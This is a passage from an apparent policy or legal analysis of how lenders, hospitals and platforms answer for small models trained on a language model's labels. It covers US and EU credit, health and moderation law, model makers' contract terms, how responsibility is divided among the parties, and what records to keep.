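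Machine-written labels raise a further problem if the small model uses age. Regulation B lets a lender score age directly only in an "empirically derived" system, and even then the lender cannot count old age against an applicant. Such a system must be based on comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants. A small model trained only on a language model's labels probably does not qualify, because nobody observed which applicants were creditworthy. The lender can avoid this problem by leaving age out of the model or by training it on repayment records instead.

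Lenders must keep consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant. This rule does not clearly cover training labels, because the labelling model's verdict on an old file played no part in the original decision. But applicants can generally sue under ECOA for up to five years, so a lender that deletes its labels and prompt after 25 months may be unable to explain how the small model acquired a disputed weight.

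### Discrimination without intent

For decades, Regulation B recognised claims of disparate impact under an "effects test". A lending practice could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Under the new commentary, which NCLC quotes, a lender's use of a neutral feature breaches ECOA only if the feature serves as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people based on that trait. According to Orrick (2026), the final rule also expanded the official commentary on credit scoring systems.

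The change matters a great deal for inherited bias, as the earlier loan example shows. Removing the neighbourhood flag closed the gap in approvals and made the small model slightly better at predicting repayment, so the lender would have struggled to defend the flag under the old test. Under the new rule, the lender can reply that the flag came from the labels and that nobody intended to disadvantage group B.

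This defence becomes weaker once the lender knows what the flag does. American courts generally distinguish between intending a harmful effect and merely knowing about it, but a decision to keep a useless proxy after an audit could serve as evidence of intent. A small model that takes race itself as an input is much more clearly unlawful, as are separate thresholds for each race. The law is less clear if the labelling model reacted to applicants' names and the small model learned that bias through their neighbourhoods. No published ruling seems to address such a case.

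The new rule may not last. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that fair-housing groups and two analytics firms sued in May 2026, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments are due to run until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October 2026. NCLC, which helps represent the plaintiffs in that case, notes that private claimants can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the question to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the CFPB may well win.

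Disparate-impact claims remain available under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not overturn the ruling. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws of their own. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may break state law.

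In these cases, the lender's defence depends on how it measured accuracy. A lender that showed a court only how well the small model agreed with the labelling model could make a useless feature, such as the flag, look like a business need.

Massachusetts has already applied its law to automated lending. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had used the average default rate at an applicant's former college as a feature, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that it had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest had also allegedly sent inaccurate refusal notices and trained models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. It agreed to test and govern its models more carefully. The settlement is not a precedent, because no court ruled on the allegations,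 but the complaint about discretionary decisions would apply at least as well to labels from a language model that nobody had checked against repayment.

### Bank guidance and mortgage buyers

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI models but excludes generative AI. A bank's small model is therefore covered, but the model that labelled its training data usually is not, because most labelling models are generative.

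The exclusion matters less than it might seem, because the guidance recommends checking the quality of the data behind a model, including data from outside suppliers. That could reasonably include labels from a vendor's language model. Banks should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, particularly if its design relies heavily on expert judgment. By the same reasoning, a bank should test a small model built on a language model's judgment against repayment rather than more of the same labels. The guidance also recommends a critical review by independent experts with enough authority to bring about changes.

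Ignoring this guidance does not in itself break any rule, but regulators can still act against a bank's unlawful or unsafe practices. The OCC, which regulates national banks, also used its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to withdraw 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

Mortgage lenders face a more direct requirement. Many sell their loans to Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two government-backed companies whose rules they must follow to do so. Freddie Mac issued rules on AI in December 2025 and Fannie Mae in April 2026. Agarwal and colleagues report that these rules require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. A lender would be wise to include the labelling model in that documentation, even if it ran only once, because the small model's behaviour depends on it.

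### Credit scoring and triage under the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, with an exception for fraud detection. It also lists systems that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients. Scoring a company is not on the list, but scoring a sole trader probably is, because a sole trader is an individual. European Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some basic statistical methods from the definition of an AI system, but it is unclear whether plain logistic regression is one of them. A lender should not rely on that exclusion when its model learned from thousands of machine-written labels.

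The most detailed duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A lender that trains a small model for its own use is both provider and deployer. Article 10 requires the provider to manage how it collects, labels and cleans its training data, to state what the data are meant to measure, and to look for and reduce harmful bias. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. The technical documentation must describe where the data came from and how the provider labelled them.

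These rules do not forbid using labels from a language model. But a lender that has only measured agreement between two language models cannot show how many errors its labels contain. A provider that found a gap in false refusal rates, like the one in the two-group loan example, would have to take suitable steps to reduce it. A regulator could also ask why a provider with usable repayment records trained on a language model's verdicts instead.

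These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them from August 2026. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms. The new dates are:

| Kind of system | Main high-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including credit scoring and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
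| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Triage software can fall into both of the first two categories. The amendment clarifies that such software should go through the medical device assessment procedure, but leaves unclear which date applies. A hospital or manufacturer would be safer preparing for the earlier date.

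A private lender that starts using a small model before December 2027 does not have to meet these duties until it significantly changes the model's design. Retraining on labels from a different language model could count as such a change because it can alter many decisions at once, but the law is unclear on this. The exemption could encourage lenders to keep using a model trained on biased labels instead of repairing it.

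Article 4a of the amendment already lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A lender should start with a matched-pair test that uses invented names, because this needs no sensitive data about real people. It would need such data to compare false refusal rates between ethnic groups. The ban on access by other parties probably prevents the lender from sending applicants' recorded ethnicity to a language model on a vendor's servers.

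Before first using a high-risk system, lenders and public hospitals will also have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Authorities that enforce equality law can obtain the system's documentation through the national regulator if they need it for their work. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and companies that supply AI models or services "used or integrated" in it. It is uncertain whether this covers a labelling model that ran only during training.

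### Automated decisions and data protection

European data-protection law already applies to these systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A lender can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to intervene.

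The Court of Justice of the European Union widened this protection in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A company that trains a small model on a language model's labels and sells the scores to lenders could therefore owe duties directly to the applicants. The language model's labels on training files differ from these scores because normally nobody uses them to make decisions about the people in those files.

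In February 2025 the same court ruled on what a person can learn about such a score. An Austrian telephone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the explanation could show how different data would have changed the result, which is easy to do with a small model. The lender in the audit example could tell the applicant that they would have got the loan if they had lived in an unflagged neighbourhood, but would find it much harder to explain why the neighbourhood should matter.

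The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, gives borrowers similar rights. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant, the applicant can ask for a person to explain the assessment and review the decision. Unlike the rights in Article 22, this right applies even when the decision is not solely automated. The lender should have reviewers read the application before they see the score, as when checking labels.

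European equality law also covers indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to services such as loans. Its test resembles the American effects test. If a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, the lender must show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender cannot show this just by pointing out that a language model wrote the labels.

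### Triage software as a medical device

In the United States, software that supports clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must give its recommendations to health professionals, not patients. The professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

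A small model that sorts patients' written complaints could fail the last condition even if it is a readable logistic regression. Its weights do not show a nurse why the labelling model rated a symptom as harmless. Staff making urgent decisions also may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, said in 2022 guidance. The agency relaxed parts of this guidance in January 2026, but that does not necessarily exempt emergency triage. An app that tells patients directly how urgent their symptoms are does not qualify for the exemption.

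If the software is a device, its manufacturer must show that it is safe and effective for its intended use. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 asks manufacturers of AI devices to describe how they established the correct answers for their data, including who labelled the cases. A manufacturer could train a small model on a language model's labels, but would need to test it on independent cases with reliable answers, such as judgments from several clinicians.

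The European Union treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Software that estimates patients' urgency from their symptoms would probably qualify, but software that only lists them in order of arrival would not. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an independent body. The class is above IIa if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

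A hospital that builds a device for its own patients can avoid some of these requirements. Among other conditions, it has to justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and it cannot pass the device on to another organisation. This exemption does not remove emergency triage from the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Discrimination in health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by American hospitals that receive federal money, as nearly all do. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to cover triage models. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

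This rule can miss bias inherited from machine-written labels. If the labelling model is given each patient's race, the small model can inherit its bias through proxies such as postcode, even when race is not among the small model's own inputs. A hospital that checks only that list of inputs would not flag the tool, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The hospital should therefore record the inputs to both models and compare missed urgent cases between groups.

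Federal enforcement against unintended disparities may be limited. NCLC describes an executive order from April 2025 that directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Hospitals still face claims of intentional discrimination, state laws and malpractice lawsuits. A separate federal law requires emergency departments to offer a medical screening examination to anyone who comes in seeking care, so they cannot send someone away unexamined because of a low urgency score.

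European Union law bans indirect racial discrimination in health care. If a triage model rates patients from one ethnic group as less urgent than others with the same needs, the hospital would have to justify the practice that caused this. The model's close agreement with nurses would be weak evidence for that justification, because the nurses may share the bias.

### Content moderation in the European Union

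The main legal duties in content moderation come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which applies to services that store users' content. The AI Act does not list ordinary moderation as a high-risk use. Under the DSA, a service that removes or restricts a post must normally give the user a specific reason, including the law or rule that the post broke and whether software detected the post or made the decision. A platform that uses a small model would therefore have to disclose that it used automation, but the DSA does not explicitly require it to disclose who or what labelled the training data.

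Online platforms, which spread content to the public, also have to let users complain for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform cannot decide them by automated means alone. Sending each complaint back to the labelling model and accepting its answer would break this rule and repeat any systematic error that caused the wrongful removal. Most of these complaint rules exempt small companies. The rules for online platforms can cover public restaurant reviews, but not private chats between a courier and a customer, because those messages are not public.

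All but small services must publish at least one report a year on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union must report twice a year and break down these accuracy figures by official EU language. Arabic and Hindi are not official EU languages, so a platform could publish every required figure without revealing errors like those in the moderation tests described earlier.

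The estimated error rate can depend heavily on which labels the small model's decisions are checked against. Suppose the model removes 10,000 posts, 300 users complain and staff restore 120 of those posts. The platform could report that staff reversed 1.2% of removals, or that 40% of complaints succeeded. Neither figure is the error rate, because most users do not complain and those who do are not typical. If moderators check a random 400 of the removed posts without seeing the model's decision, and find that 60 should have stayed up, the estimated error rate is 15%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. Checking the same posts with the labelling model could give an estimate near zero if the small model had learned the labelling model's mistakes. The platform also needs to check a sample of the posts it left up to find out how much abuse it missed.

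The largest platforms must assess and reduce serious risks to free expression and other fundamental rights, and pay for an independent audit every year. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these assessments and audits are the starting point for checking AI systems built into such platforms. Auditors could reasonably ask for error rates by dialect, since a model that removes harmless posts more often in one dialect restricts the speech of its users more than that of others.

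### Content moderation in the United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act requires services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to remove such content quickly once they know about it. These duties took effect in March 2025, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces them. The Act covers services on which users can encounter one another's content, so it may apply to a delivery app's private chat even though the DSA's rules for online platforms do not.

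Platforms must treat content as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that it meets every element of an offence, including the sender's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. The same test applies whether software or a person makes the judgment. If a labelling prompt covers only whether a message is "threatening", the labels do not match this test. A courier's message to a customer, "I know where you live, see you in five", sounds like a threat, but the offence also depends on whether the courier intended to frighten the customer or was reckless about doing so. A platform can ban a wider range of messages under its own terms, but it should then keep labels for breaches of those terms separate from labels for illegal content.

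Services must also let users complain about wrongful removals and consider freedom of expression when designing their safety measures. They must keep written records of their risk assessments. If a platform relies on a small model to meet its duties, these records should cover the model's errors, including those it learned from the labels.

### Duties and evidence about the labels

The table lists the main duties and the evidence about labels that a regulator, court or business partner could ask for. The law usually does not name this evidence.

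| Duty | Who owes it | Evidence about the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Give specific reasons for refusing a loan (Regulation B) | American lender | Proof that the reasons come from the small model's features and not from the labelling model's explanations |
| Avoid intentional discrimination (ECOA) | American lender | The labelling prompt, the details the labelling model saw, matched-pair results and the reasons for keeping any proxy |
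| Avoid unjustified disparate impact (Fair Housing Act and some state laws) | Mortgage lender, or any lender covered by such a state law | False refusal rates by group, measured against repayment or expert decisions, and results for fairer alternatives |
| Manage model risk (guidance, not binding) | Mainly American banks with over $30 billion in assets | Tests against real outcomes, and a review of labels from outside suppliers |
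| Document and oversee AI (Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae) | Lender that sells them mortgages | The labelling model's name and version, and who approved its use |
| Control data quality and bias (AI Act, from December 2027) | Provider of credit scoring or emergency triage software | The labelling procedure, error rates on a reference set, known gaps and attempts to correct them |
| Explain automated decisions and offer human review (GDPR and Consumer Credit Directive) | Lender, and sometimes the company that supplies the score | What would have changed the result, and proof that reviewers do not simply accept the score |
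| Show that a medical device is safe and effective | Manufacturer | Test cases labelled by clinicians who did not see the labelling model's verdicts |
| Prevent discrimination in health care (Section 1557) | Hospital that receives federal money | Traits visible to either model, and missed urgent cases by group |
| Report accuracy and handle complaints (DSA) | Platform, with exemptions for small companies | Error rates from random samples that people labelled independently, by language where required |
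| Assess and remove illegal content (Online Safety Act) | Service with users in the United Kingdom | A labelling rule that matches the legal test, and records of wrongful removals and missed content |

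## Dividing responsibility for the inherited judgments

The law places most duties on the organisation that makes a decision, but several other people may have shaped it. The applicant in the audit example scored 0.53, below the threshold of 0.55, and would have got the loan without the 0.17-point penalty for living in a flagged neighbourhood. The labelling model was biased against names that suggested group B, and the small model learned this bias through the neighbourhood. Suppose the applicant was creditworthy, so the refusal was wrong.

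No single label caused this refusal. The labelling model never read the applicant's file, and its bias added about 300 wrong refusals to a training set of 10,000 cases. The applicant's points total 0.13 before the decision model converts them to a score. Approval requires a score of 0.55, which corresponds to 0.20 points, so the applicant was 0.07 points short, or about 41% of the 0.17-point penalty. If the penalty shrinks in proportion to the number of wrong labels, someone would have had to correct roughly 125 of the 300 for this applicant to get the loan.

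### Five parties to one refusal

The table shows what each party knew and could have changed. In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the labelling model | That language models can be biased, but not that this lender was using one to judge loans | The model's training, and the bias tests it publishes |
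| Analyst who wrote the instruction | That the files contained names | The details that the labelling model saw |
| Vendor that trained the small model | The weight on the neighbourhood flag, but not the reason for it | The features, and the tests before delivery |
| Lender (the deployer) | That nobody had compared the labels with repayment | The source of the labels, the threshold, and whether to use the model at all |
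| Reviewer who handles appeals | The applicant's file and score | This one decision |

The analyst could have prevented the refusal by deleting the names, the vendor by dropping the flag, and the lender by testing the labels and acting on the result. Each step would have been enough on its own, so one party's failure does not excuse another's.

### Who should answer for it

On the simplest view, the lender is responsible for everything. When a car or a refrigerator causes harm, people usually hold its operator responsible, and sometimes the manufacturer if it did not work as specified. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), citing the philosopher David Gunkel, calls this the instrumental theory and argues that it fails for autonomous systems with no human operator. But a loan model has an operator, the lender, which chose the model, set its threshold and profits from the loans. The applicant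 also needs one organisation to complain to, and has probably never heard of the others involved.

The main objection is that a deployer may not know about the risks its suppliers create. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers may keep these risks confidential or may not have noticed them. The objection is weak here, because the lender could have found the bias with about 220 matched pairs. It is stronger when a vendor sells a finished model and keeps the instruction and labels secret. The lender can still test the model on its own repayment records, or refuse to buy it, but it cannot find the source of a bias.

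*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* therefore proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the regulated user remaining primarily responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a company as the owner of a system does not make the company responsible for layers it cannot control. By these standards, the analyst and the vendor bear more responsibility for the refusal than the maker of the labelling model. The maker's model contributed the reaction to names, but the maker did not know about the loans. The maker would bear more responsibility if its own tests had revealed the reaction and it had not disclosed it.

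The reviewer has the least control but may get much of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", which *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains as blaming a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.53, but not where the flag came from, will probably uphold the refusal. The lender can then say that a person made the final decision. *The Conscience Fallacy* adds that blame can also fall on the model, and that this protects the people and institutions behind it.

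Dividing responsibility by control also has a weakness. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that when different people build the parts of a system, each may answer only for their own part and ignore harm elsewhere. In the loan case, every part could pass its own check and the applicant could still be wrongly refused. The labelling model might show no penalty for Black names in a hiring test, the instruction might be clear, and the small model might agree with 99% of the labels. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes a related problem in recruitment, where legal responsibility does not match technical control.

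Other writers think nobody may be responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do, so society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for its actions. Helen Nissenbaum described a different source of the gap, the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell who is responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) lists this among Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability, along with blaming the computer, treating bugs as unavoidable, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Training makes people's contributions harder to separate. In the loan case, an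 instruction, thousands of verdicts and a choice of features all went into the single weight of −0.17.

Matthias's argument does not fit this refusal well, because bias of this kind was foreseeable and a simple test could have found it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci offer a more useful distinction between four responsibility gaps, which *AUDITA* (2026) lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In the loan case, there may be nobody who is to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the applicant, nobody who can justify it to the public, and nobody who had the job of preventing it. The lender can close the last gap by naming a person who must approve the labels before anyone trains a model on them.

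A culpability gap can remain even in a careful organisation. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the bias will miss it one time in five, even if everyone does their job properly. The lender should then still reverse the refusal and compensate for the loss. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites a supporting view from Trystan Goetze, that people can bear vicarious responsibility for a system they are closely tied to. The paper proves that accountability is impossible under certain formal conditions in groups where people and AI agents act together, but a fixed logistic regression controlled by one lender is a much easier case.

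The best arrangement is for the lender to answer fully to the applicant and then divide the cost with its suppliers according to how much control each had. The political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, as set out in *Computer Says No* (2021), helps to explain why. It requires an actor, a forum that can demand an account, a relationship between the two, an agreed content for the account, and possible consequences. An applicant can demand reasons from the lender and take it to court, but usually has no relationship with the maker of the labelling model. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective software and components, but it covers harms such as injury and property damage, so it would help a wrongly triaged patient more than a refused borrower.

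### What the model makers' contracts allow

A deployer can pass costs on to the maker of the labelling model only if their contract permits it. The contract also determines whether the deployer may train on that model's verdicts.

OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (2025) is the clearest on this point. It bars customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, but makes an exception for models that mainly "categorize, classify, or organize data", provided the customer does not distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties. A lender can therefore train a small model for its own use. A vendor that trains one and sells it to lenders falls outside the exception and has to argue that its product does not compete with OpenAI's. That would be easier for a credit score than for a moderation classifier, because OpenAI offers a moderation tool.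 The same exception appears in OpenAI's version for US federal agencies, dated April 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, lists a newer standard agreement from January 2026, so a deployer should check the current wording.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use its services to train competing models, and make no explicit exception for classifiers. Its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* contradicts itself by permitting "specialized classifiers", including content categorisation systems, while prohibiting "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which is what labelling involves. The permission is specific and the contract bans only competing models, so training a loan or triage classifier is probably allowed. A deployer that plans to rely on one for years should still get written confirmation.

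Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) also ban the development of competing models, with no exception for classifiers. The bigger problem for hospitals is that the terms also ban use in clinical practice and any use that a medical device regulator oversees. Labelling complaints to train triage software could easily fall under this second ban. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, the version dated March 2026 keeps both bans. OpenAI allows customers to process American patient data only if they have signed a separate healthcare addendum.

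Open models give deployers more freedom. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models' outputs to train other models, while those for Llama 3.1 and later allow it. A deployer that distributes the resulting model must give it a name beginning with "Llama", but this does not apply to a lender that uses its model only internally.

All the commercial terms make the customer responsible for the accuracy of outputs. OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for using outputs and judging whether they are accurate and suitable. Anthropic requires customers to decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether it needs human review, and does not promise that outputs are accurate. Google holds users responsible for what they do with generated content. None of these clauses mentions bias, so responsibility for it falls to the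 customer, as with any other error. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend customers against intellectual property claims, but not against discrimination claims.

Even if a lender could prove that a model maker was at fault, it would recover little. Both companies generally limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over 12 months. Labelling 20,000 files of 3,000 tokens each would cost $300 at an assumed $5 per million tokens. A lender pays for labelling once but may use the small model for years, so the relevant fees could be zero for a claim about a refusal two years later. OpenAI's standard agreement also requires customers to cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues it over their content, which includes the outputs they received. If a refused applicant sued OpenAI over the labels, the lender might therefore have to cover those costs. The version of the agreement for federal agencies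 omits this requirement.

These contracts bind the companies that signed them but do not reduce the lender's duties to the applicant. A lender has more room to negotiate with the vendor of the small model, and should ask for the instruction and labels, the right to test both models, and a promise to retrain if a test finds a gap between groups.

### Records that make a refusal traceable

An investigator can trace the refusal from the small model's weight back to the names only if someone kept the right records. *AUDITA* similarly argues that AI regulation requires companies to record events but achieves accountability only if the records contain enough detail to reconstruct what happened. The table lists the records the lender should keep, with invented entries for the loan case.

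| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Labelling model | Provider, exact dated version, and settings |
| Instruction | Full text, its author, every earlier draft that the team tried, and a note that the files included names |
| Date | 3 to 5 March 2026 |
| Raw verdicts | All 10,000, including failed and repeated requests |
| Human changes | 412 labels changed, with the reviewers' names and whether they saw the verdict first |
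| Known leanings left uncorrected | "Approves group B 6 points less often than group A. Cause unknown." |
| Approval | Head of credit risk, 20 March 2026 |

The lender should record the dated version of the labelling model, because many providers offer a general model name that can later point to a newer version. It should store the raw verdicts separately from the corrected labels, since overwriting the verdicts would hide the model's errors.

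Two existing formats cover most of this. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposes a standard set of questions about a dataset, including who collected it, how they labelled it and whether they kept the raw data. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposes a short summary of a model, with its intended use, training data and error rates for each group. Both formats are older than labelling with large language models, so neither has a field for the instruction given to the labelling model or for that model's version. A deployer can add the instruction and raw verdicts to the datasheet, and put the uncorrected leanings in the model card, where later users of the small model are more likely to read them.

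People have the most reason to leave the entry for known leanings blank. When the police-files team recorded Claude's uncorrected lean towards yes, the note helped later users and did the team no harm. But a lender that records a gap between groups creates evidence that it knew about the gap, which matters a great deal where liability depends on intent. Some lenders may therefore prefer not to test. A regulator or loan buyer can remove the advantage of not testing by requiring a test result in the record, so that a blank entry also counts against the lender.

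### After the small model goes into use

A small model keeps working when the model that labelled its training data becomes unavailable. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for losses from a suspension and let the company end a customer's contract with 30 days' notice. A lender that had already collected its labels from one of these models could have gone on making decisions, but it could not have run a matched-pair test on the labelling model, or labelled new cases in the same way, until that model returned.

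When a provider permanently retires a model, the lender has to label new cases with a different one. Before that happens, it should run the old model on about 1,000 stored files, plus a set of matched pairs, and keep the verdicts. Suppose the new model changes 80 of the 1,000 verdicts, 60 from approval to refusal and 20 the other way. The approval rate then falls by 4 percentage points although the applicants are the same. If the lender mixed old and new labels, the small model might associate the drop with some feature that is more common among recent applicants, such as gig work. The lender can use the reference set to check which model is more accurate, and may have to relabel its old files with the better one. A deployer that labels with an open model can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of it.

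Policy changes also make labels out of date. Suppose a delivery platform decides that "I'll leave you a one-star review" no longer counts as a threat. The small model will keep blocking these messages until the platform relabels the affected examples and retrains the model. If the platform recorded the date of each label and the instruction used to produce it, it can find the outdated labels without relabeling everything.

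Appeals give a lender a biased sample of its errors when some groups appeal more often than others. Suppose a lender has 3,000 creditworthy applicants in each group and wrongly refuses 300 in group A and 600 in group B. If 30% of those refused in group A appeal but only 10% in group B do, and every appeal succeeds, the lender will receive 90 corrections for group A and 60 for group B. It would wrongly conclude that group A has more mistaken refusals, and retraining on these corrections would help group A more. Appeals also reveal only wrong refusals, because nobody appeals against a loan they should not have got. The lender should correct every error that an appeal reveals, but still estimate its error rates from a random sample of its decisions.

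The small model's decisions also affect the data collected later. In the version of the loan example that used only the neighbourhood flag, the lender approved 80% of group A and 20% of group B. After a year, only one in five of its borrowers would come from group B, although half of its applicants do. A new model trained on their repayments would learn from outcomes instead of a language model's labels, but it would have far less evidence about group B than about group A. Lending to a small random share of refused applicants would provide some of the missing evidence.

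### When many lenders use the same labelling model

An applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can normally try another. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants in group B. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only about 3 in 10,000 of these applicants. If all five trained their decision models on the same labelling model's verdicts and copied the same mistakes, they will all refuse the same 2,000 in 10,000. An audit of any one lender would find a false refusal rate of 20% in both cases.

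Real lenders would fall between these extremes, because they use different instructions, features and thresholds. Using labels from different companies' models would not fully solve the problem either, since those models share many errors. OpenAI and Google warn customers that other users may receive similar outputs, although the warnings are mainly about who owns the text.

The idea of a responsibility gap fits this case better than it fits a single refusal. Each lender can answer for its own decision, but none of them decided to shut the applicant out of the whole market, and none can see what the others did. Only the maker of the labelling model could reduce the errors for all five lenders at once, but it has disclaimed responsibility for accuracy and may not know that any of its customers are lenders.

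A regulator is better placed to notice. If every lender recorded the name and version of its labelling model, the regulator could count how many use the same one, then use credit-bureau data to check whether they refuse the same people. Without such records, shared dependence is hard to trace, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* notes that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations depend on one another. One lender can also help by acting alone. If one of the five stopped using the shared labels and made independent errors at the same 20% rate, the number of creditworthy people in group B whom all five lenders refuse would fall from 2,000 in 10,000 to 400.
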